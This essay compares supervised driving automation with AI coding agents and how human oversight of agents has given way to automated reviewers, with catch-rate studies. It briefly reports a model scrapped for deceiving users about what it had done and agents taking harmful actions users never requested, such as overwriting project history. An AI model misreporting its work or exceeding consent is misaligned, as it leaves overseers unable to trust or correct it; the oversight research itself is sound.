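Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the clearest case of supervised autonomy that feels like full autonomy. It drives on city streets and motorways, changes lanes and makes turns. In the US it costs $99 a month, or $1,188 a year, less than half what Mercedes charged for Drive Pilot.

In October 2026 Tesla reported 1.74 million FSD subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier. Stumpf explains in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that the total includes people who bought the software outright, and that about half, roughly 875,000, pay monthly. If all the monthly payers stayed, they would bring in a little over $1 billion a year. Tesla also said 75% of its new cars in North America came with FSD in the third quarter, up from 55% in the second.

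These figures come from Tesla itself, and they don't show how long people keep paying. Every new Tesla comes with a free month of FSD. The company says the total excludes free trials, but it hasn't published cancellation rates. The 75% covers only recent buyers in one region. Su Yang (2026), reporting for Tencent Technology, says Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, so FSD subscriptions equal about 17% of that number. Many of those cars are in countries that don't allow FSD, and some have been scrapped.

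Even so, a remarkable number of people pay for a system they have to watch. Some of them may be paying partly for what they expect it to become, since Tesla has long presented FSD as a step towards a car that needs no driver, and Stumpf thinks buyers believe it will get there. Buyers who subscribe in that hope also want relief from responsibility, and are paying before they get it. It isn't possible to tell from the sales figures which buyers these are and which are happy to supervise.

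The share of driving done by the software is also uncertain. The Uber driver's estimate of 95% is a poor guide to other owners, because someone who drives full-time has unusually strong reasons to use it. In Europe, Tesla reports more than 100,000 users and more than 160 million kilometres since the first approval, or roughly 1,600 km per user. Some users have had the system for only a few weeks, and the figure excludes the distance users drove by hand.

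Tesla has made supervising feel less like work. Older versions of FSD required drivers to move the steering wheel periodically to prove they were there, while current ones use a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching the road. TechSpot reports that drivers can also choose among five driving styles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max".

### The marketing and the fine print

In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who uses FSD to run errands and visit her family. An earlier post with an 87-year-old driver said the software "can give you back your freedom". But Tesla's support page warns that none of the features can replace an attentive driver. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes personal injury lawyers who point out that the people who need such a car most may be least able to supervise it. These lawyers earn their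 living from crash claims, but the problem exists whatever their opinion, because someone who wants the car to drive because of their own slow reactions is poorly suited to correct its mistakes.

Tesla added "Supervised" to the software's name in response to a complaint by California regulators, who accused the company of misleading customers about what the software could do.

On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver has to pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. In talks with the minister, Tesla had already offered to rename the product "Tesla Assisted Driving". It also agreed that the car would exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, compared with up to 50% in the version the Netherlands had approved. In return, Germany supports approval of the system across the EU. By late October, Tesla could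 offer it in nine EU countries.

Tesla's marketing changed little with the name. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the new German page was a translation of the American one with the product's name replaced. Tesla still promises there that the system will drive "almost anywhere" with minimal intervention, and the page ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous". Tesla still uses the old name in the US.

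Germany's bargain with Tesla suggests how supervised autonomy can survive regulation. Tesla gave up a name and some speed and may get access to a much larger market, while drivers remain as responsible as before. Tesla would have had a much harder problem if the ministry had objected to the arrangement itself, and not mainly to how the company described it. If European buyers turn out to be less keen on "Assisted Driving" than Americans are on "Full Self-Driving", some of Tesla's American customers may have been paying for the name.

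### Taxis without a driver

Waymo is the main counterexample. It removed the driver, accepted the responsibility and still found customers. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that by October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and was providing more than half a million paid rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car per day. Stumpf counts 15 cities, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14. People familiar with Waymo's plans told the news site Semafor that it wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

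California's third-quarter data show more clearly how much the cars depend on people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles, and an average of 73 times an hour. If each stop took five minutes, about six people could have handled the average load for the state, although Waymo would need more at busy times.

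The amount of help the cars needed per mile didn't fall between the second and third quarters, so a fleet five times as large may need about five times as many helpers. That is still far fewer than one supervisor per car. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, a supervisor in every car costs $25 per car-hour, while one for every 43 cars, Waymo's ratio in February, costs 58 cents.

This wage probably explains why taxis went past supervised autonomy while private cars didn't. The owner of a private car sits in it anyway and supervises for free, so a carmaker that ends the driver's duty to watch takes on liability without saving any wages. A taxi company has to pay its supervisors, so removing them saves almost the whole wage, which it can use to pay for crashes. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* makes the same point about trucks, where the investment case weakens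 if a company has to pay somebody to sit in each one.

Robotaxis are weaker evidence about premise 4 than one might expect from their numbers, because passengers buy a ride and weren't responsible for the driving in an ordinary taxi either. Waymo shows that a company will accept responsibility for the driving if the business earns enough to cover the cost, but not that car owners would pay extra to be free of that responsibility.

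Waymo's growth may also be less secure than the plans suggest. Almost 48% of its miles in California in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41% in the second. Rides fell by 3% between the two quarters, although September was a record month. Waymo kept its cars off the freeways for more than two months until late July, and California ordered them off again in November.

A company that has removed the driver can also put a person back in the seat. In 2025 the self-driving truck company Aurora began a commercial service between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. A few weeks later its manufacturing partner asked for an observer in the driver's seat because the truck had prototype parts, and Aurora agreed. Aurora insisted that the observer wasn't needed for safety and wouldn't operate the vehicle.

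Tesla has begun to run taxis without supervision too. It started a service in Austin with its two-seat Cybercab on 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, its robotaxis had driven a total of nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, according to Su. That was about 6% of the roughly 54 million kilometres Waymo drove in California alone in the third quarter, but Tesla's total was growing by more than 10% a week. The US road-safety regulator has asked Tesla 21 questions about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

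### Plans for eyes-off cars

Carmakers still want to let private drivers look away from the road. Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph), and its spokesman said in January 2026 that a more useful system would arrive in two or three years. BMW has given no date but will return to higher levels once it sees a workable business. Some plans skip Level 3. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, a post by the company that supplies the car's computers, Soares describes the new S-Class as ready for Level 4 and intended partly for Uber's network. Stellantis, Wayve and Uber have also agreed to explore Level 4 taxis, but the agreement isn't binding (Vimal, 2026, *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services*).

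Dates like these deserve some scepticism. In 2021 the head of Stellantis said that AutoDrive would arrive in 2024, but the company did not announce the system until 2025 and shelved it the same year.

By March 2025, the carmaker BYD had obtained China's first licence to test Level 3 driving, and its rival NIO had approval to test Levels 3 and 4, but neither was selling cars with Level 3. A test licence shows that a government is willing to consider the technology, which is evidence against the idea that regulators everywhere will hold cars at Level 2, but it doesn't show how much Chinese buyers will pay. S&P Global Mobility reports that China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2+ and Level 3, which may remove one of Level 2+'s attractions. If drivers must hold the wheel at both levels, the main remaining benefit of Level 3 is that they can look away from the road.

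The most informative test could come from Tesla, which plans to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars by the summer of 2027, though only in approved areas and on its newest hardware. On its October earnings call, the company skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading older cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If the plan succeeds, the same car could drive the same roads with or without a duty to watch, a comparison that Drive Pilot never provided. The price and terms will matter. If the owner of an "unsupervised" car still pays for its crashes, the driver can stop watching but remains responsible, so sales couldn't settle how much buyers value being freed from watching.

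## Whether AI agents follow the same path

BMW and Mercedes sold a few buyers an option that let them look away from the road while the car drove, then withdrew it. Anthropic moved the equivalent feature for a coding agent from experiment to default in five months, at no extra charge to subscribers. Agents have therefore moved away from constant supervision faster than private cars have, though the user is still responsible for the result.

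### How most of the prompts disappeared

Until March 2026, Claude Code mainly offered a choice between frequent permission checks and none. Anthropic acknowledged that the default prompts came too often for anyone to start a large task and walk away. The alternative was a bypass mode that skipped the checks, with a command that began with the word "dangerously". That March, Anthropic released auto mode to Team plan customers as a middle option, but still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important.

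The new default in August covered the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic kept the old setting for the time being for enterprise customers and for developers who build products on Claude through its API. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the same three plans would get the new default the following week. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval by a person.

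Many users had loosened their supervision long before this. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

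These settings don't prove carelessness, since bypassing permissions on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it is sensible. Anthropic's figures don't separate those sessions from ones with access to a company's live database. The figures do show that the old default no longer matched the way many people worked. For a user in bypass mode, auto mode adds a check, and it also sets aside the broadest rules that users wrote for themselves. It doesn't reach everybody, because users who had set a different default kept it.

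Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). It also says Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Auto mode's own effect is probably smaller than 25%, because developers who adopt a new mode early may write more code anyway. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality. But even a tenth of the gain would be worth an hour of a forty-hour week, and few employers would give that up to keep prompts that users approve 97% of the time.

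Kai, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs several sessions in parallel, built a similar system before Anthropic offered one. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a colleague through Slack. Nuro's engineers hated answering permission prompts, but its security and legal staff wouldn't let them skip permissions altogether. So the demand for an automated reviewer came from a customer that bore the risk itself, as well as from a provider that wanted its agents to run for longer.

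### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The best data on how supervision changes with practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. It uses whole sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls (single actions) from the public API. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them.

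People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving the user's instruction and stopping.

Anthropic's researchers see this as a change in how users supervise agents. A new user approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. They conclude that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and they warn governments against requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that advice, though it could still be right.

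The interruptions are only limited evidence of vigilance. Refusing a permission prompt doesn't count as an interruption, so some of the rise may come from users who used to refuse prompts and now interrupt instead. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious mistakes, but most of the interruptions look like steering or impatience.

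The experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may have trusted it more from the start.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between the autumn and early January, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so the researchers argue that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If habit held users back, autonomy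 could keep rising for some time even without better models.

### What people still decide

When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for approval or confirmation only 11% of the time. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or some other access. This fits the part of premise 1 that holds up best, that users are valuable because they provide things the agent lacks.

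Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. Each user prompt led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

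Users with more expertise in the subject delegated more. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. The comparison controls for the kind of work and its estimated value. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a person whose session is going well may look more expert, so the real gap could be smaller.

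*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Before a task, the developers wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted.

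The developers reviewed code more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found the agent's code hard to check because they hadn't written it, and they had to reread everything after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. They took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee or assuming that the agent had followed a sensible plan.

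So developers had largely stopped watching individual actions a year before Anthropic changed its default. The permission prompts poorly suited people who already supervised at the beginning and end of a task. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

### Codex, dots, Muse and agents inside companies

OpenAI reached almost the same design as Anthropic about a month later. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that its coding agent, Codex, works by default inside a sandbox, a restricted area that usually covers only the current project, with network access turned off. Codex must ask for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user.

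*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how few requests reach a person. Of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The researchers also found that some users had written overly broad rules or switched to unrestricted access, and they say that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes".

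OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the software, because the sandbox stays the same size. But the swap still matters for the claim that autonomy will freeze at the supervised level, because the reviewer used to be the person responsible for the result.

Some of the supervision has moved to other staff. OpenAI (2026) explains that when it uses Codex internally, administrators set limits that employees can't override, and logs record prompts, approvals and results. When a security tool raises an alert, an AI agent reads the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team. A person with the right training may look at the problem, but usually after the action has happened.

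Agents that companies build for their own work were under much closer control, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the people behind 86 systems in use or on trial, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked whether the output was right for 74% of them, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance and let the agent act freely only within each task.

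These companies gave up some capability for reliability. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes may not be noticed until a claim fails. Others could read live systems but not change them, so an engineer had to make any changes they suggested. In the chaining model, checks this frequent are most efficient when an agent gets about 80% to 90% of steps right. Tight control was therefore a reasonable response to the AI models of 2025, but by the same calculation, fewer checks would be better today. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, but their survey is too old to show whether it has.

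In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval before any significant action, according to Ynetnews' *Your own AI personal assistant?*. OpenAI's dots, agents launched in September 2026, let users decide what they may do on their own, and a separate check runs before a dot acts (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). A dot starts with access only to its own virtual computer and asks for each further tool when a task needs it. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found these requests natural rather than annoying. By December dots were on by default for enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought and, once the user approves, requests a refund.

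Purchases have the strictest rule. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check for every purchase as a selling point. The check also creates a record of what the user allowed that would be useful evidence in a dispute. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending or categories.

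Meta has a stronger reason to drop such checks. Its personal agent, Muse, is free, and the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports. OpenAI takes no cut for now. Under Meta's plan, the company would lose its cut whenever a user abandoned a purchase at an approval screen. But unwanted purchases would lead to refunds and lost trust, which gives Meta some reason to keep the checks.

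Sellers can keep people involved whatever the provider and the user prefer. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines will block them from booking tickets. United's customers will then have to book flights themselves, which leaves their agents less autonomy than even a carefully supervised agent has.

| Product or setting | What a person approves | What runs without a person's approval |
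|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Each file edit and each command that could change the system | Reading files and similar harmless steps |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Rare cases after repeated blocks, and any plans or results the user chooses to review | Actions that pass an automated check |
| Codex, default | Actions outside the sandbox | Actions inside the sandbox |
| Codex, Auto-review | Rare cases where the reviewing agent refuses and Codex finds no alternative | Nearly everything else |
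| Dots, general tasks | Access to each new tool, and whatever the user's rules reserve | Actions that the rules allow and a separate check accepts |
| Dots, purchases | Every purchase | Searching and comparing |
| Company agents in 2025 | Usually the output, often after ten steps or fewer | The steps in between |

None of these settings changes the user's responsibility under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

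### How agents differ from cars

Unlike a crash, a coding mistake can usually be undone by restoring an earlier version of the file. In Anthropic's API data, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the total number of actions is very large. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, two would occur in every five jobs of fifty actions. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many coding jobs contain none, while most of a customer-service agent's actions may be irreversible. Software made up nearly half of the tool calls, so the share may rise as agents spread into sales or finance.

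Users keep the most control over the actions that are hardest to undo. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each step when a session can change live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a health technology company, the engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for its own publicity, so they are likely to be more careful than average. A Level 2 driver can't limit close supervision to certain moments in this way, because any second on the motorway may be dangerous.

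Extra equipment is a much smaller obstacle for AI agents than it was for cars. Drive Pilot needed expensive sensors and backup systems, whereas the automated check in Claude Code uses a little extra computing for each action, and Anthropic has stopped charging subscribers for it. The check also works in every session. The two main reasons Level 3 failed, its price and its narrow usefulness, therefore don't apply to it.

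The check is free, so its popularity can't show whether premise 4 is true. The number of people who loosened their own settings shows that they want relief from the work. But nobody has offered them the same agent at different prices, with and without responsibility for its mistakes, so their choices don't show how much they would pay to avoid that responsibility.

The handover that made Level 3 dangerous is mostly harmless when an AI agent knows it needs help, because the agent can stop and wait until the next morning. A driver who has been reading needs many seconds to understand the road again, and at 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres in each of them. Of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond without causing a problem, and some teams ran them hourly or overnight. If an agent doesn't know it needs help, its user has less time to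 react than a driver does. At roughly ten actions per prompt and 45 seconds per turn, an agent acts every few seconds, too fast for anybody to read each action and step in.

One programmer can run several agents at once. Suppose each agent asks for approval ten times an hour, and a careful answer takes two minutes. Approvals for one agent then take 20 minutes of the programmer's hour, and approvals for three take all of it. If the programmer starts a fourth, some requests have to wait or get less attention. Every additional agent makes careful approval less practical, but running several is one of the main ways to get more out of them. Carmakers don't face this pressure because a driver can watch only one car.

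Employers also pay professional users for their time, so they have the same reason to save on supervision that Waymo had. But an employer can let its staff run agents unwatched without the provider accepting responsibility, because the employer already bears most of the losses from faulty work and no equivalent of traffic law requires the programmer to watch. The employer can decide by weighing the wages it would save against the expected cost of mistakes.

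Professionals are better supervisors than drivers in some respects. Software companies reviewed pull requests and ran tests long before they had agents, so an agent's code can get a check at the end that a car journey doesn't. But agents are spreading beyond people with that training. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, in every function, and anyone with a $20 ChatGPT subscription can have a dot. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novices who ran into trouble gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Somebody who can't rescue a failing session is unlikely to notice a subtle fault in one that seems to have succeeded.

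### What became of the supervisor

For single actions in coding, software has largely replaced the supervisor, which goes further than premise 2 predicted. Glancing at each prompt took less effort than checking it carefully, but it still stopped the agent and interrupted the programmer, which an automated check does not. In coding agents, the nominal supervisor who clicks "approve" fifty times turned out to be temporary. Premise 3 does not hold either, because the providers removed most of the watching without taking on the responsibility.

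Agents still ask people to approve purchases, outgoing messages and changes to live systems. These requests have become fewer and more important, which could improve supervision if users notice the difference between a rare request and a routine one. The check on purchases may not last, given OpenAI's plans for spending limits.

Supervisors now mostly review plans and finished results instead of single actions. At Nuro, an agent can start at ten in the evening and leave three pull requests by morning, and an engineer then reviews work that nobody watched. Whether this is real oversight depends on how much time the engineer spends on the review. If auto mode leads to 25% more pull requests and the hours for review stay the same, each one gets 20% less time. Removing the approval prompts saves very little time to make up for that, since fifty reflexive clicks at five seconds each take about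 four minutes.

A reviewer of finished work also depends on what the agent reports. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. A programmer who approves each command would at least have seen which ones ran, but someone who reads only the final summary would have to check the logs or repeat part of the work to find out. In the same week, a journalist testing a dot had it help fill in a document for an insurance broker, using a lease, city websites and budget papers. Checking that document properly means opening the same sources, which is most of the work the dot was supposed to save.

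Some sessions run with nobody there to supervise. Anthropic excluded this non-interactive use from its study of 400,000 sessions, although it makes up a substantial share of Claude Code activity. A scheduled agent that compiles notes overnight has no one to answer a prompt, so a person can't catch a mistake until they read the result, which they may never do.

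## How well supervisors catch errors

The programmer with fifty approval prompts and the engineer who finds three finished pull requests in the morning must both notice when something is wrong. One large experiment, run for a company that sells agents, has now tested how often people manage this with AI agents. Much older research has studied plant operators and drivers. Together they suggest that people are bad at watching reliable machines and get worse the longer they watch. It is less clear how much harm this causes.

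### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for a supervisor whose job is to reduce risk. The supervisor must have the power to change the system's behavior or its effects. They must know enough to recognize an imminent risk and the action that would avert it. They need self-control, meaning the ability to choose that action, carry it out and stay attentive. Finally, they must want to prevent the harm.

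The programmer asked to approve a three-line command has the power to stop it by clicking "deny". The other conditions are less likely to hold. The programmer can see the command but may need ten minutes to work out its effect on the billing code. By the fiftieth prompt, the programmer is focused on an email and mainly wants to finish.

A supervisor's power can also be an illusion, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of a stop button that doesn't work. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These findings concern feelings rather than catch rates, but somebody who feels unconnected to the outcome has little reason to look closely.

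The first three conditions are also roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues define an effective supervisor as one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, a supervisor who couldn't have understood the danger or stayed alert isn't morally to blame for missing it, even if a law or contract makes them liable for the damage. The driver whose car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs therefore has a better excuse than the programmer who could have read three lines and chose not to.

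### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why jobs supervising automation go wrong. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to deal with the abnormal. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

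Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself may now be an inexperienced one. But operators have to take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need to be more skilled than average. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator who has to act within seconds can't.

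Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as programmers can click "approve" without noticing what they approve.

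A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, then asks a person to check its decisions. That person can't follow each step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Rare errors make this worse because checking seldom finds anything. A programmer who reads fifty requests a day will find two or three bad ones daily if one in 20 is bad, but only one every forty working days, on average, if one in 2,000 is bad. Most of us would stop reading well before forty days had passed, and might never learn what we had missed.

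A permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so the programmer doesn't have to catch a brief signal, as someone watching a dial does. The half-hour limit therefore doesn't apply directly. Habit probably causes more missed errors here than fatigue does.

### What approval rates can't tell

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the company was reporting 97%, though the two figures may cover different groups of users.

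Neither figure measures how many bad requests users catch. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than real users approve. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users pay less attention, or that newer models make fewer bad requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Researchers can measure the catch rate only if they know which requests were bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant bad requests deliberately.

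### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

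The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw a dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it only about 5% of the time. Auto mode's performance didn't change with the length of the session.

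The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode also missed. They caught six of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 137, or 15%, of the commands auto mode blocked. Adding a tester after the automated check would have helped very little, raising the total catch rate from 89% to 89.6%. Even if the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the rate would have risen only to about 90.5%.

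The 13.6% figure may not apply to programmers in general. The testers lost nothing if a command deleted the project, and they were probably keen to finish. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, and also knows what they asked for, which is important for judging whether an agent has gone too far. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes often look reasonable.

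The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, not the same people fresh and tired, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If slower or more careful testers answered fewer prompts, they would be missing from the late group, and their absence would explain some of the decline.

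The study also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. This matters because a tester who refused every request would have had a perfect catch rate and been useless. There is such a figure for an early version of auto mode, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic benefits when agents run longer without interruption, and it published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It also chose the commands and the comparison. Still, the gap is too large for ordinary bias to explain. Even if programmers working on their own projects caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

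Auto mode has also faced harder tests than this one.

| Check | What it had to catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, all sessions | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | One planted command per session | About 5% |
| Auto mode | The same planted commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 83% |
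| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company | 93% |

The 52 real actions are the most realistic test but also the smallest. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

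Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the early version of the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. People working on their own projects are best placed to catch this kind of error because they know what they meant. The 1,053 testers in the experiment didn't have that advantage. Anthropic says that switching from careful manual review to the early version would arguably be a step backwards.

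Real sessions give some support to the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. The comparison shows that manual approval didn't prevent these harms, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

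### Drivers learn what the car checks

Research on drivers avoids two of these problems, because the drivers used real cars on their own trips and the researchers didn't sell the cars. Most of it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which the insurance industry funds. In a 2022 survey, regular users of three Level 2 systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (2022).

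Video from inside cars shows that drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s with a Level 2 system to 29 commuters near Boston for four weeks each. Analysts coded the video for activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone. In an earlier trial with ten drivers, inattention became more than twice as likely by the end of a month with the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

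The 29 drivers fell into three groups, because Volvo updated the software twice during the research. The first two groups became more distracted with the system on in the second half of the month. The third was distracted from the beginning, for over 30% of the time it used the system. This group had the newest software, with more urgent warnings, but the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways and emphasised the system's benefits in their training. The samples are too small to show whether the warnings backfired or the other differences caused the distraction.

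A companion study followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot as they drove a Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car judged attention only by whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of those cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

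The rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth because drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time to silence them. Video showed that they were looking away and taking both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each warning. A manager who saw only the escalation rate would have thought they had become more attentive.

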